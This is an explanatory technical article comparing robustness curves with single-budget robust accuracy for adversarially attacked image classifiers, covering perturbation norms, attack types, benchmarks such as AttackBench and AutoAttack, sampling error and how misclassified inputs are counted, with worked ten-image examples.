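# Robustness curves versus adversarial accuracy at a single perturbation budget

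## What do robust accuracy at one budget and a robustness curve each measure?

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes an image's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. For CIFAR-10, a research dataset of small colour photographs, the list has ten labels, including "truck" and "automobile". The usual measure of a classifier is its clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images that it labels correctly. Clean accuracy is a poor guide to how the classifier behaves when someone deliberately alters the images. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) credits Christian Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing that a small change to an image, often too small for a person to detect, can change the label a classifier gives it. In an extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a network that sorts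 photographs into a thousand classes, mislabel images by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines adversarial examples as inputs designed to force a machine learning system into an erroneous output. Adversarial robustness is the ability to withstand them, and researchers measure it in two ways. They can set a limit on the size of the change to an image and count the test images that the model classifies correctly under every change within that limit. Or they can find the smallest change that causes an error on each image and plot the distribution of those sizes.

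### The size of a change

Both measurements need a ruler. Most work on images uses one of four norms, each of which turns the difference between the original and the altered image into a single number:

- ℓ0 counts the pixels that differ at all, however large the differences.
- ℓ1 adds up the absolute differences over all pixel values.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences.
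- ℓ∞ is the largest difference at any one pixel value.

Under ℓ0, Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once if any of its three colour values has changed, whereas *Foolbox* (2017), which describes a Python library for testing robustness, counts every changed value separately. A small ℓ0 budget lets an attacker change a few pixels drastically, while a small ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel slightly.

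The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. Budgets in ℓ∞ are often written as fractions such as 8/255. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) trace the denominator to the storage format. Each pixel's red, green and blue values are stored as 8-bit whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every colour value in the image at once, each by up to 8 of the 255 steps in either direction, or about 3 per cent of the range. A red value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. A red value of 3 can fall only to 0, because the altered image must still be valid.

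The size of a perturbation budget depends on the norm used to measure it. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual budgets for CIFAR-10 as 12 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and shifting each by 8/255 changes the image by about 96 in ℓ1 and 1.7 in ℓ2, far over the other two limits. None of these norms closely matches human perception. Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance metric perfectly measures perceptual similarity, and they use these norms largely because earlier work did.

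### Two optimisation problems

Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of all test images that the classifier labels correctly under every change of size at most ε. At ε = 0 it equals clean accuracy. An image that the classifier gets wrong without any change counts as a failure at every budget, although some researchers leave such images out.

Robust accuracy is hard to compute because it requires checking every permitted alteration of an image. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) gives the exact condition for a single image: the network is robust if and only if no permitted alteration makes a wrong label score higher than the right one. Proving this is rarely practical for a large network. Researchers instead run attacks, which are programs that search for a damaging alteration, and treat an image as safe if they find none. An attack can miss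 a damaging alteration that exists, so robust accuracy measured this way tends to be too high.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) describes two conflicting aims of an attack: causing an error and changing the image as little as possible. Attack designers usually treat one aim as a constraint and optimise the other, which gives two families of attacks. In the table, x is the image, with d colour values between 0 and 1, y is its correct label, δ is the change, f is the classifier, and L is the loss, which grows as the classifier assigns less probability to the correct label.

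| | Fixed-budget attack | Minimum-norm attack |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ | minimise ‖δ‖ₚ over δ |
| Main constraint | ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε | f(x + δ) ≠ y |
| Valid image | x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ | x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ |
| Result for one image | an error within ε, or none | a distance |

The minimum-norm problem is older. Szegedy and colleagues posed a version of it when they first described adversarial examples, minimising the squared ℓ2 distance needed to produce a particular wrong label. The fixed-budget problem owes much of its prominence to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which made it the inner step of a training method. This step finds a high-loss version of each training image within the budget, and the outer step adjusts the network to lower that loss. The paper's attack, projected gradient descent (PGD),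 repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss and, if the result is outside the budget, moves it back to the nearest permitted image.

A correctly classified input can have a higher loss than a misclassified one. The common cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct label. If a ten-class network puts 0.20 on the correct label and about 0.09 on each of the others, it answers correctly with a loss of 1.61. If it puts 0.45 on the correct label and 0.55 on a single rival, it answers wrongly with a loss of only 0.80. The search uses the gradient of the loss to find stronger perturbations, but robust accuracy depends only on the labels.

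The size of the solution to the second problem links the two measurements. This size, d(x), is the minimal adversarial distance of image x, and it is zero if the classifier already mislabels x. Carlini and Wagner likewise count a change of 0 for the 20 per cent of cases that a classifier with 80 per cent accuracy gets wrong. An error exists within budget ε exactly when d(x) ≤ ε. Even a perfect fixed-budget attack therefore shows only whether d(x) ≤ ε for the chosen ε, whereas a perfect minimum-norm attack finds d(x) itself, which determines the answer for every budget.

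### From distances to a curve

Once each test image has a distance, the robustness curve follows by counting:

ρ(ε) = (number of test images with d(x) > ε) ÷ (number of test images)

Robust accuracy at 8/255 is ρ(8/255), the height of the robustness curve at ε = 8/255. Scionis and colleagues define the curve this way, with the same strict inequality, so an image whose distance is exactly ε counts as non-robust at budget ε.

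Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) named the robustness curve and gave its first general definition in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*. They wanted the analysis of robustness not to depend on the choice of one threshold and one norm. Their curve plots error, so it rises. For each ε, it gives the probability that a randomly drawn input has some point within distance ε that the classifier labels wrongly. It starts at the ordinary error rate, and one minus its height is ρ(ε). Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) had introduced a similar measure in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*. Their "adversarial frequency" is the share of inputs whose distance to the nearest change in the model's own prediction is at most ε, whether or not the original prediction was right. Terminology still varies. Cinà and colleagues use the term security evaluation curves, and *Benchmarking Adversarial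 Robustness* (2019) uses "accuracy vs. perturbation budget" curves because accuracy at a few chosen budgets may not fully reflect a model's behaviour.

ρ is one minus the cumulative distribution function of the distances. It never rises as the budget grows, because a larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does. On a finite test set, ρ is a step function that drops at each distance in the data by the share of images with that distance. The curve therefore determines the sorted list of distances, and vice versa. A single robust accuracy gives only the number of distances on either side of one budget.

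Two models with the same full robustness curve may still fail on different images, because sorting discards the images' identities.

### An example with ten images

Suppose that two invented models, A and B, face the same ten test images, and that the exact minimal distances in ℓ∞ are known. In units of 1/255, and sorted separately for each model, they are:

- Model A: 0, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 9, 9, 10, 11
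- Model B: 0, 0, 0, 3, 5, 7, 14, 16, 20, 25

Without any perturbation, model A mislabels one image and model B mislabels three, so their clean accuracies are 90 and 70 per cent. At any budget above zero, a model still correctly classifies the images whose distances exceed that budget. At a budget of 8, model A correctly classifies five images, with distances of 9, 9, 9, 10 and 11, and model B correctly classifies four, with distances of 14, 16, 20 and 25.

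| Budget (in 1/255) | Robust accuracy of A | Robust accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 70% |
| 4 | 80% | 60% |
| 8 | 50% | 40% |
| 12 | 0% | 40% |

Model A has higher robust accuracy than model B at every budget below 9. At 9, attacks succeed on three more of model A's images and its robust accuracy drops from 50 to 20 per cent, while model B's stays at 40. The budget at which the order of the two models reverses is called the crossing. Model A's robust accuracy reaches zero at 11, and model B's stays above zero until the budget reaches 25.

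A benchmark that ranks models at 8/255 would correctly put model A first by ten points at that budget. But model A would also score 50 per cent if its five surviving images had distances of 100 instead of 9 to 11, and then the crossing would disappear and model A would be ahead up to a budget of 99. Model B's score of 40 per cent also does not distinguish between the three images that it got wrong before any change and the three that it lost to changes of 3, 5 and 7.

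Researchers disagree about whether any of this counts against the ranking. The case for a single budget starts from the view of Carlini and colleagues that a defence (a model or method offered as robust) needs a stated threat model, which specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, they argue, its claims are often either impossible to falsify or trivially false. The budget is part of the attacker's capabilities. If a defence is claimed to resist ℓ2 changes of size up to 1.5, an adversarial example outside that limit may be worth knowing about, but it does not break the defence. By that standard, if the agreed limit is 8/255, model A is the more robust of the two, and accuracy at 12/255 does not affect that ranking. Carlini and colleagues still recommend plotting accuracy against budget, mainly to check that the attacks work.

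Risse and colleagues argue that one threshold cannot be enough to compare models. They object that the customary budgets were adopted without justification, and that a freely chosen budget can make either of two models look much better than the other. They want curves to become the standard tool. Scionis and colleagues make the same argument against RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their robust accuracy at one reference budget. In their view, robustness is a function of the budget, and a ranking at a single budget is unstable wherever curves cross. The two camps agree on the definitions and arithmetic but disagree about whether one point on the curve is enough to call one model more robust than another.

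## How is a robustness curve computed, and how far can it be trusted?

Computing exact distances is infeasible for large networks, so researchers estimate them with attacks, or measure the curve's height at a few budgets and estimate the rest of the curve from those points. They measure the computation required in queries, each of which is one forward or backward pass through the network. An ordinary attack step takes two queries, a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute its gradient.

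### One run of a minimum-norm attack

The method that needs the least compute is to run a minimum-norm attack once on each image and record the size of the change it finds. Sorting these sizes gives the curve, as Carlini and colleagues describe.

Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack shows how such a search works. It looks for the altered image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max(Z_y(x′) − max Z_i(x′), 0)

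where Z_y is the network's raw score for the correct label and the inner maximum runs over the scores Z_i of all the wrong labels. The first term is the squared size of the change. The second is positive for as long as the correct label leads, and the constant c sets how heavily it counts. If c is too small, the search settles for a tiny change that causes no error. If c is too large, the search accepts a bigger change than it needs. The attack therefore runs a binary search over c.

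The recorded distance should be the distance to the closest adversarial example found during the attack's search. Cinà and colleagues note that many implementations return only the last image of the search, which may not be the closest. Their benchmark, AttackBench, monitors every query and keeps the closest adversarial example.

### A search over budgets for each image

Running a fixed-budget attack repeatedly at different budgets can also narrow down an image's distance. Suppose an image's distance under model A is 9 (in units of 1/255, as before) and the search starts with the range from 0 to 16. The attack fails at 8, then succeeds at 12, 10 and 9, so after four runs the distance lies between 8 and 9. Each run halves the range, so ten runs would narrow a range of 64 units to a sixteenth of a unit.

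Binary search assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one. This is true of a perfect attack, but a real attack can fail at 12 even though an error exists at 9, and the search then looks only between 12 and 16. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack, is especially prone to this. It moves every colour value by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss, so a larger step can jump over a region of errors. In the appendix to *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues run a line search for FGSM, which tries budgets in sequence, before the binary search. For the basic iterative method, which takes many small steps, they use binary search and run the attack for 20 iterations at each budget.

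The total computation is the number of budgets tried times the computation for one attack. Cinà and colleagues allow 10 search steps within 2,000 queries per image, which leaves about 200 queries, or 100 iterations, for each budget. Searching more budgets therefore weakens the attack at each one, unless the total number of queries rises.

### A grid of budgets

The last option is to rerun a fixed-budget attack on the whole test set at several budgets and join the points. This requires no assumption about how success at one budget relates to success at another, and it suits attacks that come as a fixed package. The best known of these is AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that RobustBench uses for its rankings. Two of the four are versions of Auto-Projected Gradient Descent (APGD), a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The others are the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack and Square,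 which doesn't use gradients.

AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence and stops working on an image once one succeeds, so the number of queries it needs depends on the model. Scionis and colleagues measured an average of 192 queries per image on a model whose robust accuracy at 8/255 was zero, and 6,687 on a model whose robust accuracy was 67.8 per cent, or roughly 100 queries for each percentage point. At this rate, ten budgets with an average robust accuracy of 50 per cent would require about 50,000 queries per image.

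Between two grid points, the curve can lie anywhere between the two measured accuracies. A grid at 0, 4, 8 and 12 shows that the curves for models A and B cross between 8 and 12. Straight lines between the points put the crossing at 8.8, close to the true value of 9, but they also give model A a robust accuracy of 25 per cent at a budget of 10, when the true figure is 10 per cent.

### Why the measured curve is too high

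When an attack returns a distance d̂(x) for an image x, it has found an image at that distance that the model misclassifies, so the minimal distance d(x) is at most d̂(x). Every image with d(x) > ε therefore also has d̂(x) > ε, and the measured curve counts every image that is truly robust at ε and perhaps some others. It lies on or above the true curve at every budget. Further search can lower the curve but never raise it, because a new distance replaces the old one only if it is smaller.

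The size of the error depends on how steep the curve is. Suppose that an attack overshoots by one unit on each of the nine images that model A classifies correctly, and returns 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 10, 10, 11 and 12. At the reference budget of 8, the measured robust accuracy is 50 per cent, which is correct, so a test at that budget alone would not reveal the overshoot. At 9, the measured figure is still 50 per cent, but the true figure is 20 per cent.

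*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) gives some direct evidence on the size of the overshoot, using networks small enough to solve exactly. It compares the distances found by a pool of strong attacks with the true distances from MIPVerify, an exact solver, on networks for CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits). The two sets of distances are strongly linearly correlated across the datasets, architectures and training methods in the study. The paper suggests using a fitted line to correct the overestimates, but a corrected distance is only an estimate and no longer a guaranteed upper bound. Whether the same line would fit a network far too large for an exact solver is an open question.

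A regular overshoot does little harm to a comparison. If an attack returned distances 10 per cent too long on every image of both models, the crossing between A and B would move from 9 to 9.9 and the order on either side would stay the same. Trouble starts when an attack works better on one model than on the other:

- *A hidden crossing.* Suppose that the attack is exact on model B but returns distances three times too long on model A's five most robust images, 27, 27, 27, 30 and 33 instead of 9, 9, 9, 10 and 11. Model A now appears to be ahead at every budget until its curve reaches zero.
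- *A false crossing.* Suppose instead that model B's four most robust images really had distances of 8.5, and that the attack missed those errors and returned 14, 16, 20 and 25. The measured curves would cross at 9 as before, although the true curve of model A would never fall below that of model B.

Changing the attack can reverse the order of two models even at a single budget. Scionis and colleagues tested the same CIFAR-10 models with AutoAttack and with their own attacks at the ℓ2 reference budget of 0.5. Under AutoAttack, the model they label C4 was more accurate than C5, at 70.9 per cent against 70.3. Under their strongest attack ensemble, C5 was ahead, at 70.4 per cent against 70.1. These gaps are a few images in a thousand, and all four figures are upper bounds on the models' robust accuracy, so the true order is unknown.

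### Rejecting a model early

The one-sided error has a practical use. Scionis and colleagues consider someone who already has a well-tested model and wants to know whether a new candidate improves on it. Call the established model F and the candidate G. Their attack ensembles come in sizes of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, and each larger ensemble contains all the runs of the smaller ones. Adding queries can only lower a curve, so at every budget

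ρ(G, 12,000 queries) ≤ ρ(G, 4,000 queries).

If G's curve after 4,000 queries per image already lies below F's curve after 12,000, then G's curve after 12,000 must also lie below it, so the tester can reject G without running the remaining 8,000. If the two curves are close or overlap, the tester continues the same run with more queries. The tester cannot accept G early, because a G that looks better after 4,000 queries may look worse after 12,000.

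Their example is a pair of CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ attacks. The curve of C9 after 4,000 queries lies entirely below that of C6 after 12,000, and they conclude that C9 is less robust at every perturbation size. The rule can't establish this, because C6's curve is also an upper bound, and a stronger attack could in principle lower it below C9's. Proving that C9 is worse would require a certified lower bound on each of C6's distances, which gives a curve that approaches the true one from below. The conclusion is still very plausible at the reference budget of 8/255, where the attack ensembles leave C9 with 36.0 per cent accuracy and C6 with 66.7. AutoAttack, run separately, leaves C6 with 66.5. The order would be wrong there only if both sets of attacks had missed errors on about 300 of C6's 1,000 images.

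### Signs of a broken attack

A robustness curve may not show that the attack used to compute it was weak. Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks, most of which test whether a result is consistent with something that must be true of any working attack.

A simple check on a robustness curve is to increase the budget until accuracy reaches zero. With no limit on the change, an attacker can replace the image with a picture of something else, so an attack that still fails must be faulty. Firm limits also apply at much smaller budgets. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image into the same solid grey, and no classifier can then do better than guessing. On MNIST, the median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is below 9, so a claimed median distance to an adversarial example above 9 must be wrong.

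Cinà and colleagues ran this kind of check on more than a hundred attack implementations. The Foolbox library's version of an attack they label BB found misclassified versions of only about 38 to 43 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, depending on the norm, even with no limit on the size of the change. A curve drawn from those distances would level off far above zero.

Accuracy should also never rise as the budget increases. Checking this is useful for a grid, where each point comes from a separate run and a rise indicates a fault. The check can't reveal faults in a curve built from sorted distances, because sorting ensures that the curve never rises.

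Other checks compare attacks with one another. An iterative attack should beat a one-step attack. An attack that uses the network's gradients should beat one that sees only its outputs, both on average and on nearly every image. If it does not, the model may have gradient masking, which makes its gradients less useful to an attack without making the model more robust. Doubling the number of iterations should not produce more errors if the attack has converged. Carlini and colleagues say that gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 iterations, but they cite a case that needed a million.

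They warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that completely ineffective defences probably exist that would pass all of it.

### Scoring the attacks

The checks catch broken attacks but do not measure how far a working one falls short. AttackBench attempts this with a score, which Cinà and colleagues call optimality. They run every attack in a pool on the same model and images, and for each image they keep the smallest distance that any of the attacks found. These distances define the best curve that the pool can produce, which Scionis and colleagues later named the attack frontier. The score of attack a on one model is

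(ρ(0) · ε₀ − area of a) ÷ (ρ(0) · ε₀ − area of the frontier)

where ρ(0) is clean accuracy, ε₀ is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero, and each area is the area under the curve from 0 to ε₀. The product ρ(0) · ε₀ is the area that would remain if the attack never succeeded. An attack scores 1 if it matches the frontier everywhere and 0 if it finds nothing up to ε₀. The average over several models is the attack's global score.

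Model A has a clean accuracy of 0.9, and its frontier reaches zero at a budget of 11 if the pool is perfect, so the product is 9.9. The area under the frontier is 7.0. The attack that overshoots by one unit has an area of 7.8 up to the same budget, so it scores (9.9 − 7.8) ÷ (9.9 − 7.0), or about 72 per cent. Its weakness shows only when the whole curve is scored, because it was exactly right at a budget of 8.

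Keeping the smallest distance found for each image is stricter than keeping the best attack at each budget. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) assembled 576 attacks from interchangeable parts and took the lower envelope of their accuracy curves as the standard. Suppose one attack finds distances of 2 and 10 on two images, and another finds 10 and 2. At a budget of 5, each attack fails on one image, so the envelope is at 50 per cent. But the smallest distance for each image is 2, so robust accuracy at 5 is zero. A real adversary would try both attacks on each image, which is why Carlini and colleagues also ask for the worst case image by image.

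Cinà and colleagues used this score to compare 102 implementations of 20 attacks, each with at most 2,000 queries per image. Scores for the same attack could differ greatly between implementations. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ1, the original APGD code scored 90.9 per cent, while the version in the ART library scored 26. ART's default was five random starts instead of one, which used up the queries before the search reached smaller budgets. A fixed-budget attack with a per-image search over budgets can also beat attacks designed to minimise distance. In ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, APGD with this search scored 97.5 per cent, against 90.8 for PDPGD, the best of the minimum-distance attacks, but was about two and a half times slower.

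AttackBench scores an attack against a frontier, which is the best result from one pool of attacks. This is a weaker test than *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) suggests when it presents AttackBench as a way to assess whether attacks come close to the smallest possible perturbations. If every attack in the pool misses the same error, the frontier misses it too, and an attack can score 100 per cent even though its distances are far too long. Exact distances are a stricter standard where they exist. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* provides a dataset for measuring attacks against them, UG100, which contains adversarial examples from both the solver and the attacks it compares.

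### The 2026 attack ensembles

No attack in AttackBench reached a global score of 100 per cent, which suggests that different attacks succeed on different images. Scionis and colleagues (2026) therefore combine seven minimum-norm attacks, each run for up to 500 steps, or 1,000 queries. They add five runs from random starting points where the attack allows it, and nine runs that each steer the image towards one of the nine most likely wrong labels. For each image, the ensemble keeps the smallest distance found by any run.

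Running everything to the limit would take a lot of computation, so a greedy algorithm chooses what to run. It starts with no attacks. At each step it considers every way to start or extend a run, in units of 100 queries, and makes the change that most improves the ensemble's average score per query added. It stops when the query total is used up or no change improves the score. Some attacks get very few queries. In ℓ1, the main run of Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) gets just 100 in every ensemble, while the two versions of the new APGD attack get most of the total.

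That attack, APGD_min, turns APGD into a minimum-norm attack that finishes in a single run. It keeps APGD's steps but gives every image its own budget, which changes as the search proceeds:

1. It estimates the distance to the nearest error from the gradient, as if the network were linear, and sets the first budget accordingly.
2. If a step produces an error, it shrinks the budget towards the size of the smallest successful change so far. If not, it expands the budget.
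3. It makes these adjustments smaller as the run goes on, and scales the step size with the budget.
4. At set checkpoints it halves the step size and restarts from the best adversarial example found.

The experiments cover 30 models trained to be robust, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 test images for each model and norm. The greedy algorithm chose ensembles using only 17 of the models. The other 13 were held out to test whether the ensembles also work on new models. They do, with an average score within 0.4 percentage points of the score on the first 17.

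The table compares the 12,000-query ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out models. The mean scores for AutoAttack are calculated from the individual results that Scionis and colleagues report.

| | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole curve: models on which the ensemble is at least as strong | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| Whole curve: average score of AutoAttack | 97.8% | 97.1% | 99.2% |
| Whole curve: average score of the ensemble | 98.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
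| Reference budget: models on which the ensemble is at least as strong | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| Reference budget: average robust accuracy under the ensemble, relative to AutoAttack | 0.6 points lower | 1.5 points lower | 0.2 points higher |

Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. In ℓ2, the ensembles are stronger both when measured over the whole curve and at the reference budget, and on one ImageNet model they cut robust accuracy from 20.3 to 15.5 per cent. In ℓ∞, the norm for which most of these models were trained, the ensembles are stronger when measured over the whole curve but slightly weaker at the reference budget.

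The comparison over whole curves may favour the ensembles, because the greedy algorithm selects them for their area and not for their accuracy at any one budget. Scionis and colleagues point out that this puts the ensembles at a disadvantage at the reference budget, and by the same reasoning it helps them over the whole curve. The frontier is another possible source of bias, since it comes from the same pool of attacks as the ensembles and excludes AutoAttack. However, it affects the count of wins only through ε₀, the budget at which the measurement of area stops. On any one model the two scores share a denominator, so the attack with the smaller area wins whatever the frontier's area is. The frontier has more effect on what the percentages mean, because a score of 99.6 per cent against a frontier built from one's own attacks is weak evidence of closeness to the true minimum.

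Interpolation is the more serious worry. AutoAttack returns no distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model, nine percentiles of the frontier's distances plus the reference budget, and joined the results with straight lines. Where a curve flattens towards its tail, the line runs above it and makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is, while the reverse happens where a curve steepens, so the net error could have either sign. Model B gives an idea of how large the error could be. A perfect attack on it would score 102 per cent if it were measured only at budgets of 0, 4, 8, 12 and 25 and the results were joined with straight lines. Ten well-placed budgets should do better than five, but the average gap in ℓ∞ is only about 0.3 percentage points, so even a small error could matter. It would be fairer to sample the ensemble's curve at the same ten budgets and interpolate it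 in the same way.

The results at the reference budget involve no interpolation. They support the ensembles clearly in ℓ2 and moderately in ℓ1, and are best read as a draw in ℓ∞. The ensembles use 12,000 queries per image to compute a whole curve, whereas AutoAttack uses fewer than 7,100 on any held-out model to compute a single point. As Scionis and colleagues acknowledge, the ensembles cannot properly test a model that masks its gradients, because every attack in the pool relies on them. AutoAttack includes Square, which does not use gradients.

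### Sampling error

Even exact distances would describe only the images in the test set. If those images are a random sample from a larger population, the curve has sampling error that no attack can reduce.

At one budget, robust accuracy is a simple proportion. With n images and a true proportion p, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95 per cent interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction. Near 50 per cent with 1,000 images, that is ±3.1 percentage points. This interval is valid for a budget chosen in advance. Someone who looks along the whole curve for the place where two models differ most needs a band that holds at all budgets at once. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality provides one. It bounds the probability that the sample curve strays from the population curve by more than t at any budget:

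P(largest gap > t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives t = √(ln 40 ÷ 2n), or ±4.3 points with 1,000 images.

| Test images | One budget, near 50% | Whole curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±4.3 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 points | ±1.9 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 points | ±1.4 points |

Scionis and colleagues used 1,000 images per model and norm. Cinà and colleagues used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 from ImageNet, while *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* used 10,000 from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 from ImageNet. With only ten images, as in the example of models A and B, the band would be ±43 points, and the crossing at 9 would be no evidence that the curves cross on other images. The bands also leave out the attack's error, which always makes a model look more robust than it is and does not shrink as the test set grows.

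Comparisons between two models can be much sharper than these figures suggest, provided that both face the same images. Some images are easy for every model and some are hard for every model. They add to the uncertainty of each model's accuracy but cancel out of the difference, which depends only on the images that one model withstands and the other does not. Let b be the number that only the first model withstands and c the number that only the second does. The difference in robust accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

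√[((b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²) ÷ n]

Suppose two models keep 50 and 47 per cent of 1,000 images at some budget, with b = 65 and c = 35. The difference is 3.0 points with an interval of ±2.0, so the first model is probably better on the wider population. If the models had been tested on separate samples of 1,000 images, the interval would have been ±4.4 points and the result inconclusive. To get a band along the whole curve, one can resample the test images many times, keeping each image's two distances together, and measure how much the difference between the curves varies.

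A paired comparison requires the result for each image, which a published curve does not contain. If a research group releases only its curves, others must use the wider intervals of an unpaired comparison. Releasing each image's distance in test-set order would take almost no effort and would allow paired comparisons. It would also let others combine their own attacks with the published ones by taking the smaller distance for each image.

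## How should inputs that the model already gets wrong be counted?

Even with exact distances, the height of a robustness curve depends on how researchers count test images that the model mislabels in their original form. Carlini and colleagues point out in a footnote that papers often count an altered image as an adversarial example only if the model labeled the original correctly. Some papers instead count any altered image that the model labels differently from the original. This choice can change which of two models looks more robust.

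### Three conventions

The minimal adversarial distance d(x) is the size of the smallest change that leaves image x with a wrong label. A second distance, m(x), ignores whether the label is right:

m(x) = size of the smallest δ for which f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

If the model labels x correctly, d(x) and m(x) are equal. If it mislabels x, d(x) is zero but m(x) is still positive, because changing the model's answer, possibly to the correct one, requires some change to x.

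Let N be the number of test images and M the number that the model classifies correctly, so that clean accuracy is M/N.

| Convention | Robust share at budget ε | Value at ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance zero | ρ(ε) = (images with d(x) > ε) ÷ N | clean accuracy |
| Exclusion | (images with d(x) > ε) ÷ M = ρ(ε) ÷ ρ(0) | 100% |
| Prediction change | (images with m(x) > ε) ÷ N | 100% |

Standard robust accuracy follows the distance-zero convention. This convention is useful for measuring how often a classifier will be right when an attacker can alter every input, because a wrong answer does the same harm whether or not an attacker caused it.

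Göpfert and colleagues call the prediction-change version, plotted as an error, the margin curve. They introduce it as a way to exclude points that the model initially misclassifies. Their formula actually keeps those points and measures how far each one is from losing its wrong label. As a result, the margin-based share is never below robust accuracy:

margin-based share = ρ(ε) + (images that the model mislabels with m(x) > ε) ÷ N

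Dividing the distance-zero curve by clean accuracy gives the exclusion curve. The margin curve takes extra work because it also requires running attacks on the misclassified images.

### Excluding errors can reverse a ranking

In the ten-image example, exclusion divides A's curve by its clean accuracy of 0.9 and B's by 0.7.

| Budget (in 1/255) | A, all images | B, all images | A, errors excluded | B, errors excluded |
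|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 80% | 60% | 88.9% | 85.7% |
| 6 | 60% | 50% | 66.7% | 71.4% |
| 8 | 50% | 40% | 55.6% | 57.1% |
| 12 | 0% | 40% | 0% | 57.1% |

At a budget of 8, model A leads by ten points on robust accuracy but trails by 1.6 points once the images each model already gets wrong are excluded. The budget at which the two curves cross falls from 9 to 6. The median distance changes even more, from 8 for A and 6 for B over all ten images to 9 for A and 14 for B over the correctly classified ones.

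The order reverses whenever the ratio of A's robust accuracy to B's is smaller than the ratio of their clean accuracies, which is 90 ÷ 70, or 1.29. The robust ratio is 1.33 at a budget of 4, so A stays ahead, but it falls to 1.25 at a budget of 8, so B moves ahead.

### Attack success rate

Exclusion often enters a comparison through the attack success rate. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* computes accuracy under attack over all N test images. For an untargeted attack, which aims at any wrong label, the success rate counts the images that the model labels correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, and divides by M. Provided that the attack does not accidentally correct any errors,

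success rate = 1 − ρ(ε) ÷ ρ(0)

The attack success rate is 100 per cent minus the value of the exclusion curve. At a budget of 8, a perfect attack has a success rate of 44.4 per cent against model A and 42.9 per cent against model B. Subtracting B's rate from 100 gives 57.1 per cent, but its robust accuracy is only 40 per cent, because the result must also be multiplied by clean accuracy. A success rate reported without clean accuracy is therefore of little use for comparing models. Carlini and colleagues ask for clean accuracy for a different reason, which is that any loss of accuracy on ordinary images may be unacceptable if attacks are rare and errors under attack are not very serious.

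A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong label. For these attacks, the benchmark divides by N, the number of test images, instead of M, the number the model classifies correctly, so targeted and untargeted success rates are not directly comparable. For example, one of the benchmark's CIFAR-10 models has a clean accuracy of 66.3 per cent on the 10,000 test images. If an untargeted attack made the model misclassify 3,000 of the images it had classified correctly, the attack's success rate would be 45 per cent. If a targeted attack changed the same 3,000 to their target labels, and no other image received its target label, the success rate would be 30 per cent.

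The untargeted success rate works well for comparing attacks on a single model. M is then the same for every attack, so the ranking of the attacks does not depend on the denominator, and no attack gets credit for the model's own errors. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) followed this logic in a contest between attacks, using 15 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chosen so that the target models classified all of them correctly.

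### Different models, different images

Excluding inputs that a model already gets wrong makes models harder to compare, because each model is scored on its own set of images. A more accurate model is also tested against attacks on images that a weaker model misclassifies, and those images are likely to be the hard ones.

Suppose further training corrects model B's three errors, but only just, so that those images now have distances of 1, 2 and 2. The new version is at least as good as the old one on every image at every budget, and its robust accuracy at 8 is still 40 per cent. With errors excluded, however, its score falls from 57.1 to 40 per cent, because the three corrected images now count and none is robust at a budget of 8.

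Excluding errors can also raise a model's score when the model gets worse. If model A mislabelled the four images with distances of 4, 5, 6 and 7 even without perturbation, its clean accuracy would fall from 90 to 50 per cent, but its score at a budget of 8 with errors excluded would rise from 55.6 to 100 per cent.

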